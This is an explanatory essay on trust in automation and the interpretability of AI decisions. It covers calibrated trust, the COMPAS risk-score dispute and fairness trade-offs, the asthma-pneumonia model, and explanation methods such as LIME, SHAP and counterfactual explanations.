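| Purpose | Why did its designers build it, and is this use what they intended? | Benevolence |

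A pump controller's performance is its record of keeping the juice at the right temperature, its process is how it adjusts the flow, and its purpose is the job its designers intended it to do. People also infer one of these from another. An operator who knows how the controller works can estimate how it will perform in an unusual situation, and one who has only watched it perform may guess how it works.

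Trust between people often starts with observed behaviour and only later becomes faith in the other's motives, but trust in a machine can develop in the opposite order. In one experiment, operators given a written description of the automation's purpose trusted that purpose before they had seen much of its performance. Lee and See conclude that trust depends on whatever information is available at the time. They expect it to be fragile when it has only one basis, such as a good record that one failure can spoil.

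An operator's trust in a machine is partly a feeling, so it does not depend on information alone. Lee and See quote a worker who used to judge a boiler by its sound, its smell and the colour of its fire, and who felt uneasy when computer control took these away.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust is calibrated when it matches what a machine can do. Trust that exceeds the machine's capability, which Lee and See call overtrust, can lead to misuse, while trust that falls short of that capability can lead to disuse.

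Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Resolution is poor if a program improves from 70% to 95% accuracy and a user's trust barely changes. Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular part of the machine or a particular moment. A user with high functional specificity trusts each function according to its own record. A user with high temporal specificity adjusts their trust as soon as conditions change, such as when a sensor gets dirty.

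An invented example shows why calibration on average is not enough. A radiologist and a program each read 100 mammograms of fatty breast tissue and 100 of dense tissue, which is harder to read. The radiologist knows their own accuracy on each kind but only the program's overall accuracy, 82.5%. For each kind, the radiologist follows whichever reading they believe is more accurate, their own or the program's.

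| | Fatty tissue | Dense tissue | Total correct out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 95 | 70 | 165 |
| Radiologist alone | 90 | 75 | 165 |
| Radiologist's estimate of the program | 82.5 | 82.5 | 165 |
| Result with this estimate | 90 (overrides the program) | 70 (follows the program) | 160 |
| Result with a correct estimate for each kind | 95 (follows the program) | 75 (overrides the program) | 170 |

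The radiologist trusts the program too little on fatty tissue and too much on dense tissue. The radiologist's estimate of the program's overall accuracy is exactly right, but the two still do worse together than either would alone. With better functional specificity, meaning trust that matches the program's accuracy on each type of tissue, they would get ten more answers right without any change to the program.

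The example treats trust as an estimate of accuracy and leaves out the feelings that Lee and See describe. Operators in the pasteurization experiments did show functional specificity, since their trust in similar but independent controllers did not fall when one controller developed a fault. Keeping trust specific was probably easier for them than for the radiologist, because the controllers were visibly separate, whereas the program gives every answer on the same screen.

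Trust also takes time to adjust. In Lee and Moray's data, a temporary fault reduced trust most at first, and the effect then faded exponentially. After a time t, the share of the initial drop that remains is e^(−t/τ), where the time constant τ differs between situations. About 37% of the drop remains after one time constant and about 5% after three. A short time constant means high temporal specificity. Their model accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation.

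Lee and See describe a feedback loop that can keep operators from correcting misplaced trust or distrust. An operator who distrusts a pump controller runs the pump by hand, and so never sees the controller working well. One who trusts it checks it less often and may miss occasional faults. Two operators who start with slightly different levels of trust can therefore diverge until one uses only manual control and the other only automatic control. The loop is weaker for a machine that only gives advice, because people can compare its advice with the outcome even when they don't follow it.

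### Explanations in expert systems

Trusting a machine on Lee and See's process ground requires some understanding of how it works. Researchers at Stanford University had tried to provide this in the 1970s with MYCIN, a program that helped doctors choose drugs for patients with meningitis or bacterial infections of the blood. MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies rules people have written from specialists' knowledge. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues expected both experts and non-experts to accept such a program more readily if it could explain its actions.

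A much simplified MYCIN rule might be that if bacteria are round, grow in chains and hold a certain stain, they are probably streptococci. When MYCIN prompted the doctor to enter whether the bacteria grew in chains, the doctor could ask "why" and see the rule that would use the answer. Asking "why" again showed the goal that the rule served, and repeating the question led step by step to the program's main goal. Asking "how" about a conclusion showed the rules that had produced it. MYCIN could provide these explanations because it recorded its chain of reasoning.

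These explanations were faithful because they showed the rules the program had applied, but they did not always give doctors or students what they needed. William Clancey, one of MYCIN's researchers, reused the explanations in a program for teaching medical students and was surprised by how little they achieved. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey argues that the rules condensed deeper models of disease. A student could see which rule linked the chains to streptococci, but not why the link held, because the program did not contain that knowledge.

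In 1975, Clancey labelled a printout of MYCIN's rules "What Mycin Knows". Clancey recalls that more than a decade later, it seemed more accurate to call them the team's representations of what three named doctors knew. The rules were readable because specialists had already put their knowledge into medical terms. Displaying rules to explain a decision did not carry over to models that learn from data. A neural network trained on mammograms is built without specialists first putting their knowledge into words, so it has no written rule to display when a doctor asks why.

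Showing the arithmetic behind a score would reflect the system's reasoning as faithfully as MYCIN's answer, but doctors could not use it. For models too large to be read directly, as a small decision tree can be, researchers turned to post-hoc explanations, which are easier to follow but may not reflect what the model did.

### From automation to AI

Lee and See expected trust to matter most when a machine is too complex to understand fully, which makes their account an obvious choice for AI. Recent work still uses their account and that of Parasuraman and Riley. One example is *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, which is about AI agents that support people's decisions under time pressure.

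Benevolence and integrity are harder to apply to automation than ability is. Mayer and colleagues limited their definition of trust to parties whom the truster sees as acting "with volition". Lee and See acknowledge that automation has no intentions of its own, and that loyalty and benevolence are among the most central elements of trust between people. They replace benevolence with the purpose designers gave the machine, but the two differ. A casino slot machine does what its designers intended, yet few people would call it benevolent towards the player.

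Integrity changes in a similar way, from following acceptable principles to having a suitable algorithm. A classifier can't make or break a promise about how patients' images will be used, as a company can. Even if software can be trusted in some sense, these two grounds for trust fit the company that sells it, or the hospital that uses it, better than the program. Researchers still ask users to rate a system's integrity in questionnaires, including the widely used one that Jian and two colleagues published in 2000. The answers may partly reflect what users think of the company.

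An experiment that Lee and See describe gives some support to this division. Participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant and could hand over a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another person, though the same automatic controller ran it either way. Their trust fell quickly in both cases when performance declined. But a social consideration, how trustworthy they thought they seemed to others, affected their decisions to hand over the pump only when they believed a person was in control.

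Benk and colleagues distinguish AI from traditional automation by its ability to learn. The pasteurization controllers did one narrow job by a fixed method, so an operator's experience of them stayed relevant. A company can replace a learned model overnight, and the level of trust that suited the old version may not suit the new one. A single language model can summarize a contract, write software and answer a medical question, with different accuracy at each. To calibrate their trust, a user would need a separate estimate of its accuracy for more kinds of task than they could test.

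Operators of a simulated plant could also see the results of their decisions within minutes. A radiologist who dismisses a program's warning about a mammogram may not learn for two years that the woman had cancer, and may never learn it if she moves to another hospital. The radiologist therefore gets little chance to calibrate their trust through experience, and has to depend much more on published test results and the people who report them.

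## Complaints about opaque decisions, 2015 to 2018

Research on automation mostly concerned people who operate machines. The ethical criticism that grew after 2015 focused more on the people a system's output describes, such as defendants, patients and loan applicants. A pilot who distrusts the autopilot can switch it off, but a defendant usually cannot refuse a risk score and may never learn how a company calculated it. Critics began to describe opacity, the difficulty of seeing how a system reaches its outputs, as a wrong done to such people.

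### Three kinds of opacity

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons people cannot follow an algorithm's decisions. A company or government may keep the algorithm secret to protect it from competitors or from people who would game it. The people affected may lack the training to read code, which Burrell calls technical illiteracy. Even an expert with full access may fail to follow a learned model, because its calculations over thousands of features do not match the way people reason.

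Spam filters are one of Burrell's examples of this mismatch. A person recognizes a scam email by its story, such as a stranger who needs help moving a fortune abroad. A simple filter adds up weights for individual words, many of which look harmless on their own, and these weights do not provide the kind of reason a person would give.

Complaints about "black boxes" often confused secrecy, which is a lack of transparency, with a lack of interpretability, which means that a model is too complex for people to understand. Publishing the code would end the secrecy, but readers would still need to know how to program, and even programmers could not make sense of a network of millions of numbers. In the two best-known cases of the period, a score used in criminal courts was opaque mainly because its maker kept the formula secret, and a model of pneumonia risk was opaque because it was a neural network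 that nobody could interpret.

### Six ethical concerns

Also in 2016, Brent Mittelstadt and four colleagues reviewed the academic debate in *The Ethics of Algorithms* and sorted its criticisms into six concerns.

| Concern | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Inconclusive evidence | People act on a correlation that is only probable and may not be causal |
| Inscrutable evidence | Nobody can see how the data led to the conclusion |
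| Misguided evidence | The data are poor or biased, so the conclusion is too |
| Unfair outcomes | The resulting action treats some people worse, even if the evidence is sound |
| Transformative effects | Algorithms change how people see the world and limit their privacy or autonomy |
| Traceability | Nobody can find the cause of a harm or the person responsible |

Interpretability is most directly relevant to inscrutable evidence. The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI*, which uses the same wording, says people can reasonably expect the link between data and conclusion to be "intelligible and open to scrutiny". It attributes inscrutability to both a lack of access to datasets and the difficulty of tracing how a large number of features contribute to one output. These causes correspond roughly to Burrell's secrecy and mismatch.

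Interpretability is a means of addressing three other concerns. An engineer who can read a model may spot a bad input (misguided evidence), a stand-in for race (unfair outcomes) or the step that caused a mistake (traceability). Interpretability helps much less with the remaining two, because an uncertain correlation stays uncertain when everyone can see it, and a perfectly readable system for tracking employees would still invade their privacy.

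*Mapping the public debate on ethical concerns* soon applied the list outside philosophy, using it to classify a year of articles about algorithms in leading British newspapers.

### The COMPAS risk score

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a tool made by the company Northpointe to estimate, among other things, whether a defendant will commit another crime. It gives a score from 1 to 10 based on 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. In May 2016, the investigative news organization ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, which described the software as biased against black people. The article opens with Brisha Borden, a black 18-year-old who, with a friend, had briefly taken a child's bicycle and scooter. COMPAS rated her a higher risk than a white man with convictions for armed robbery. He went on to commit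 another serious crime, and Borden did not.

One such pair could be a coincidence, so the journalists also tested the score on a large group. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. They matched the scores to court and jail records by name and date of birth. They counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The table covers 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants. Its first and last rows are calculated from ProPublica's counts.

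| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored 5 or more, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Scored 4 or less, among those who reoffended (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those who scored 5 or more | 63% | 59% |
| Correct predictions (accuracy) | 64% | 67% |

Accuracy was similar for Black and white defendants, but the errors tended to overstate risk for Black defendants and understate it for white defendants. Among those who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a score of 5 or more.

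ProPublica also writes that the score correctly predicted reoffending 61% of the time, which is the share of people scoring 5 or more who reoffended. The score's accuracy for all 7,214 defendants, of all races, was 65%. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right 55% of the time.

Northpointe replied that the score was fair because it meant about the same for everyone. Among defendants with higher scores, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this predictive parity and agrees that COMPAS satisfies it. She also shows that a score with this property must have unequal error rates when the groups reoffend at different rates, as they did here.

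Suppose that in each of two invented groups of 1,000 people, a score flags 60% of those who will reoffend, and 60% of those it flags do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 160 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 27% |

The score has the same meaning in both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders, yet a harmless person in Group A is much more likely to be flagged. Group A contains more reoffenders, so the score flags more people in it, and 40% of those flags are wrong in either group. The larger number of wrong flags then falls on a smaller number of harmless people. Chouldechova gives the general relationship as

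FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here p is the base rate (the share of the group who reoffend), PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, their FPRs and FNRs cannot both be equal. Changing the cut-off doesn't solve this, and error rates also differed by race when only scores of 8 or more counted as high.

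Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions. The first is that a score of, say, 70% means a 70% chance in each group. The other two are that the average score is equal across groups among people who reoffend, and among people who do not. A score can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate. The theorem applies to any method of scoring, including human judgement.

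ProPublica and Northpointe could therefore both be right about the numbers while disagreeing about which kind of equality matters. A judge who reads a score wants it to mean the same for every defendant, whereas a defendant who will not reoffend cares about the chance of being flagged anyway. Chouldechova shows how that chance could affect sentences under a simple policy that gives flagged people the longest sentence allowed and everyone else the shortest. The average gap in sentence length between the groups is the difference in their chances of being flagged, multiplied by the difference between the two sentences. If the sentences were one year and three years, ProPublica's false positive rates would mean that, among defendants who would not have reoffended, sentences were about five months longer on average for black defendants than for white defendants.

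The base rates are also questionable. Arrests only record whom the police caught, so if the police arrest black people more readily for the same behaviour, the 51% and 39% partly reflect policing.

Calculating the error rates required only the scores and later arrests, not the formula, although the dispute is often described as being about opacity. Publishing the formula would not have made the two kinds of equality compatible either, because the same mathematics applies to a score with a public formula.

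ProPublica estimated that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher risk score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal records and later behaviour. Northpointe told ProPublica that the formula included education and whether a defendant had a job, but withheld the calculations as proprietary. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how much of the gap came from such factors, or argue about whether a court should count them.

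### A secret score in court

Two months after ProPublica's article, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) on whether a court could use such a score in sentencing. Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report prepared for the sentencing included COMPAS scores, which were high for all three risks measured. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The judge nevertheless ruled out probation, citing the risk assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, and imposed six years in prison followed by five of supervision.

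Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS at his sentencing violated his right to due process (fair legal procedure). He said that he could not check the accuracy of a score whose method was secret, that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence, and that the tool took gender into account. David Thompson, an expert witness for Loomis, testified that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

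The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal. It ruled that judges may consider a COMPAS score within certain limits, and that the score had not been decisive in this case because other factors supported the sentence. The sentencing judge had said that the sentence would have been the same without it. The justices also noted that Loomis could check the answers about himself for errors. He could find a wrong number of past arrests this way, but not how much each arrest counted toward the score.

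Future reports to judges would have to carry warnings, including that the method is proprietary and that nobody had validated the tool in Wisconsin, according to *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* (Today's General Counsel). *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (Urban Milwaukee) reports that the court also referred to analyses by ProPublica and others as raising concerns about race.

The court allowed judges to use the score despite its lack of transparency, but tried to limit how much they relied on it. This compromise is awkward because a score that only confirms what a judge has already decided adds little, and if the score changes the decision, the defendant cannot examine how it was calculated. Judges who are warned that the method is secret still don't know how far to discount the score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wrote separately that the court's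 lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

### COMPAS against lay people

A court might accept a secret method more readily if it predicted much better than people. Officials had used COMPAS to assess more than a million offenders since 1998, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). But Julia Dressel, then a student at Dartmouth College, told Popular Science for *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing* that she and computer scientist Hany Farid could find no research proving that tools like COMPAS did better than people.

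In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants from ProPublica's data, with details such as age, sex and criminal record but not race, and learned after each answer whether it was right. Individuals were right about 62% of the time. Groups of 20 deciding by majority were right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

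The participants also wrongly predicted that 37% of the black defendants who did not reoffend would do so, compared with 27% of the white ones, although nobody had told them the defendants' race. The base rates and the criminal records were enough to produce a gap.

Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues objected in a published reply that the software had outperformed the typical individual, and that people had matched it only when the answers of 20 were pooled. The objection is reasonable because a defendant faces one judge, but these participants had no legal training and saw only a few facts about each case.

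Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment under similar conditions and got nearly identical results. But algorithms predicted better than people on three other datasets, and the gap was especially large when participants were not told after each answer whether they were right. Judges rarely get immediate feedback, so the original experiment probably overstated human accuracy. It does not support the broader conclusion that people predict crime as well as algorithms do.

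Dressel and Farid also found, more importantly for interpretability, that a simple formula with only two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, was about as accurate as COMPAS with its 137. Other researchers later matched COMPAS's accuracy with short lists of readable rules. In Broward County, at least, the secret formula seems to have been barely more accurate than one a defendant could check by hand.

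### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known medical case did not involve secrecy. In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. When comparing a patient who died with one who survived, it gave the patient who died a higher risk about 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted factors.

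The team decided against using the neural network on patients. Another program, which learned readable rules from the same data, had produced the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. But asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The doctors worked out that hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could look inside it to check, or to find out what else it had learned.

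Rich Caruana and five colleagues returned to the data in 2015, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. They used a model that adds up a separate contribution from each factor and from some pairs of factors:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here p is the chance of death, β is a constant, and each f is a curve or map that the program learns from data. A doctor can look at the graph for one factor, such as age, and see how much each value raises or lowers the predicted risk. The graph for asthma showed a lower risk, and so did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. The doctor can remove or redraw a misleading graph without retraining the whole model. The readable model was also slightly more accurate on these data than the best of the less readable models tested.

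Testing the model's accuracy would not have revealed the danger, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they get intensive care and 20% would die at home. A model trained on hospital records predicts 5%, which matches the death rate in other records from the same hospitals. If a hospital then uses the model to send 1,000 such patients home, 200 die instead of the predicted 50. Correcting the model to predict 20% would have lowered its measured accuracy, because only 5% of these patients died in the test records.

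The model was correct about how often these patients died under existing care. The hospital needed to know how often they would die without that care, and the records contained almost no such cases. This problem comes from using past data to choose treatments, and making every model readable would not solve it. Readability helped in this case because the pattern was strange enough for a doctor to notice. A doctor could miss a false pattern that agreed with medical intuition. The case is therefore good evidence that reading a model can catch a mistake that standard tests miss, but it provides little evidence of how often this will happen.

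### New programmes and conferences

In August 2016, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, invited proposals for a programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence. Work began in 2017 and lasted about four years. DARPA wanted methods that would make learned models easier to explain while keeping them accurate, and help users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. It required research teams to test their explanations on users and to check whether the explanations improved the users' performance at a task.

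DARPA's examples included an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to act on a computer program's recommendation, and an operator who sends out an autonomous vehicle. Both are closer to the operators in older research on automation than to Loomis. The programme shared some vocabulary with critics of COMPAS, but its main purpose was to help people use AI well, and it did not aim to give defendants grounds for an appeal.

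Researchers concerned with the people affected by AI decisions set up their own workshop and conferences. The workshop, on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, first met in 2014 alongside a large AI conference. It led to a separate conference, now called FAccT, which first met in New York in February 2018. The first AIES conference met in New Orleans the same month. Researchers could then publish on these subjects without persuading reviewers at a general AI conference that the subjects belonged there.

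### Did these events cause the rise of the keywords?

Concern about opaque decisions predates ProPublica's article. The fairness workshop began two years earlier, and Burrell's paper and the pneumonia paper also came first. The European Union adopted its data protection law, with a much-disputed right to explanation, a month before the article. DARPA issued its call three months after the article, but a military research programme usually takes longer than that to plan, and DARPA gave military reasons for the call.

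The influence of ProPublica's work on fairness research is much easier to show. Papers by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues discuss it in their opening pages, and Chouldechova's paper and one by Dressel and Farid use data that ProPublica published. These papers are about error rates and accuracy, though, so they are weaker evidence of an effect on "interpretability" or "trust". DARPA probably affected research on explainable AI, because it paid people to write papers on the subject. It is unknown how many of those papers would have appeared without the funding.

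Mainstream AI research changed little at first. Prates and colleagues searched the titles of papers at leading AI conferences for ethics words, using a list drawn partly from the topics of the first AIES conference. Fashionable technical terms such as "deep learning" had become more common since the early 2010s, but ethics words had not increased substantially. The two general AI conferences showed some growth in ethics words, while the results for the two machine learning conferences were inconclusive. The study ended around 2018, too early to detect a slow response to events in 2016, and the new conferences may have drawn ethics papers away from the older ones.

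Qiu and colleagues link the growth in AI ethics articles after 2015 to greater worldwide attention to the subject, but they don't test whether the attention came first or which events produced it. A test could trace citations and funding from specific events to later papers, and compare the results with those for topics that had no scandal or grant programme. The spread of neural networks is an obvious rival explanation. As more organizations replaced simple formulas with models that nobody could read, demand for interpretability would probably have grown even if nobody had examined the scores from Broward County.

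## Explaining single predictions and defining interpretability, 2016 to 2020

Caruana's team dealt with the asthma error by building a model that doctors could read. Other researchers kept the unreadable models and looked for ways to explain individual predictions. The best-known methods from 2016 and 2017 are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. All three are post-hoc, so a company can apply them to a model it already uses.

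### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which describes how a classifier behaves around a single input. A classifier may be too complicated to describe as a whole, but its behaviour may still be simple across very similar inputs.

Suppose a classifier has decided that a message from an online discussion group is about atheism. LIME first makes thousands of copies of the message, each with some words removed at random. It runs every copy through the classifier and records the predicted probability of "atheism". It then gives more weight to copies that more closely resemble the original. Finally, it fits a simple formula to the weighted results, with one number for each of a few words. A positive number for "Posting" means that the word raised the predicted probability of "atheism". For images,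 LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of removing words. It uses only the classifier's outputs, so it works with any model.

In mathematical terms, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimizes

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))².

Here f is the classifier, x is the original message, z is an altered copy, and z′ records which words the copy still contains. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, and σ sets how quickly. L is therefore the simple model's squared error, with closer copies weighted more heavily. Ω is a penalty for complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite for any formula with more than a fixed number of words, which rules out long explanations.

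They also point out two weaknesses. A classifier might label photographs "retro" because of their brown tint, and greying out patches could not reveal this. If the classifier behaves erratically even on close copies of the input, no short sum will describe it faithfully.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME's explanations were faithful by training readable models that used at most ten words for any product review, so they knew which words mattered. The explanations included more than 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence for small models, but nobody can run the same check on a large neural network because nobody knows in advance which inputs matter to it.

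### Trust in LIME's experiments

The classifier for messages about Christianity and atheism was right about 94% of the messages held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words from the messages' headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier's accuracy was only 57.3% on web pages about the two subjects. A second classifier, trained after the researchers had removed many such words, was more accurate on the web pages (69.0%), even though its lower accuracy on the test messages (88.6%) would have made it look like the worse choice.

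Ribeiro and colleagues showed people recruited through Mechanical Turk explanations of both classifiers' predictions and asked which classifier would do better in the real world. Most chose correctly, most often when LIME supplied the explanations and a second program picked a varied set of messages to explain. A cruder explanation method also worked fairly well. In another experiment, people with no training in machine learning deleted words that seemed irrelevant to religion. After three rounds of under four minutes each, the classifiers were clearly more accurate on the web pages.

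In the best-known experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. They then showed the students the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow.

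| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cause | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The fall in trust was appropriate, since the classifier was bad. But no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change. The experiment also did not include a good classifier, so it could not show whether explanations help people tell good classifiers from bad ones or just make them more suspicious.

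Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use, but both definitions use the word "trust" itself. Their experiments measure several different things as trust. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, which is a belief about its performance. In an experiment with simulated users, a program counted a prediction as trusted if removing the words that the researchers had marked as untrustworthy would not change it. None of the participants had anything to lose from a wrong prediction.

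Writers on ethics nevertheless adopted both definitions. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) applies them to a judge deciding whether to act on a reoffending score, and to a justice minister deciding whether courts should have the software.

### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME's results depend on choices such as σ, for which its inventors had no firm rule. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) turned to game theory for a more principled method. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to divide a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. Several researchers before Lundberg and Lee had applied this to models by treating the inputs as the players and the prediction as the winnings. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a sum with one number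 for each input, and they proposed Shapley values as the standard for all six. They called their approach SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations.

In an invented example, a bank's model scores loan applicants from 0 to 100 based on two facts, their income and whether they have ever missed a payment. These facts divide applicants into four equally common groups. The bank lends to anyone who scores 65 or more.

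| Income | Missed a payment | Never missed a payment |
|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | 10 | 60 |
| £45,000 | 70 | 80 |

An applicant who earns £30,000 and has missed a payment scores 10. The average score is 55, so SHAP divides a shortfall of 45 points between the two facts. Someone who knew only the applicant's income would expect a score of 35, the average of 10 and 60, while someone who knew only about the missed payment would expect 40, the average of 10 and 70. The effect of each fact depends on which one is considered first, so SHAP averages the effect over both orders.

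| | Effect of income | Effect of missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 35 − 55 = −20 | 10 − 35 = −25 |
| Missed payment first | 10 − 40 = −30 | 40 − 55 = −15 |
| Average (SHAP value) | −25 | −20 |

The general formula for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ].

F is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second is the change in the expected score from adding i to S. With two inputs, both shares are one half, as in the table.

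Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once. The values must add up to the prediction, here 55 − 25 − 20 = 10. A missing input must get a value of zero. If a model changes so that an input contributes more, whatever the other inputs are, that input's value must not fall. LIME's usual settings can violate the first and third conditions.

The proof establishes how to divide the points, but a refused applicant may not care about the points. At this bank, everyone earning £30,000 is refused and everyone earning £45,000 gets the loan, so a missed payment never changes a decision. SHAP still attributes 20 of the 45 points to the missed payment when it is used to explain the score, but would give it a value of zero if used to explain the decision. An applicant who receives SHAP values would need to know whether they explain the score or the decision.

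A model with 20 inputs has more than a million possible sets, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical and Lundberg and Lee estimate the values from samples. They also usually assume that the inputs are independent of one another. If people on low incomes miss payments more often, the program gives too much weight to combinations that are rare among real applicants.

Lundberg and Lee also compared SHAP with human judgement. In one test, they told 52 people about three men who together earned $1 for each question their highest scorer answered correctly. The men got five, four and zero questions right, so they earned $5 in total. Shapley's formula gives them $3, $2 and $0 respectively. People's answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with the other methods tested. This suggests that the formula matches common intuitions about fair credit in very simple cases. The test did not measure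 whether SHAP values help people understand an unfamiliar model.

### Counterfactual explanations

The refused applicant probably wants to know what would have got them the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people this. Their example uses the same two incomes as the invented bank: the applicant earned £30,000 and was refused, but would have got the loan with £45,000. A counterfactual explanation of this kind gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have produced a different result, without describing the model's inner workings.

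To find one, a program holds the model fixed and searches for an altered applicant x′ that minimizes

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term is small when the altered applicant's score is close to the target y′, and the second is small when the altered applicant resembles the real one, x. The program raises λ until the score is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues calculate the distance d by dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies between people, then adding up the results. This favours explanations that change only one or two inputs.

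The invented bank's table is small enough to search for counterfactuals by eye. A higher income alone raises the score to 70, which is enough, while a clean payment record alone raises it to 60, which is not. The SHAP values of −25 and −20 made the two facts look almost equally important, but only the higher income would change the decision by itself.

The results depend heavily on how the program measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. With a simple distance measure that ignored the inputs' different scales, the program reported that one student would have needed an earlier grade average of 8.4, about double the usual American maximum. It also produced fractional values for race, which was always 0 or 1 in the data. Scaling the inputs solved the first problem,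 and forcing race to be 0 or 1 solved the second.

The counterfactuals for black students then included a change of race to white, which is direct evidence that the network treated race as relevant. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race made no difference, because it describes only one of many ways to change the result. A bank could therefore report a counterfactual that is true but useless, such as being ten years younger. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals.

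### What counts as interpretable

Some researchers asked what interpretability methods were supposed to achieve while others were inventing them. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that papers often called a model interpretable without saying what they meant, and he distinguished several meanings of the term.

A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from input to prediction in a reasonable time. The invented bank's table easily meets this standard. A model's size matters more than its type, so a decision tree with thousands of branches may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

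A model is decomposable if each of its parts has a meaning a person can understand, such as a branch for patients whose blood pressure is over 150. Lipton warns that these meanings can be fragile. In a formula for the risk of flu, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the formula also includes old age and weak immunity, presumably because people at high risk are more likely to get vaccinated. Lipton also considers how well people understand the training procedure, such as whether they can prove that it will settle on a single solution.

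Post-hoc explanations are a separate category because they can be useful without showing how the model works. Lipton compares them to the reasons people give for their own decisions, which may have little to do with what happened in their brains.

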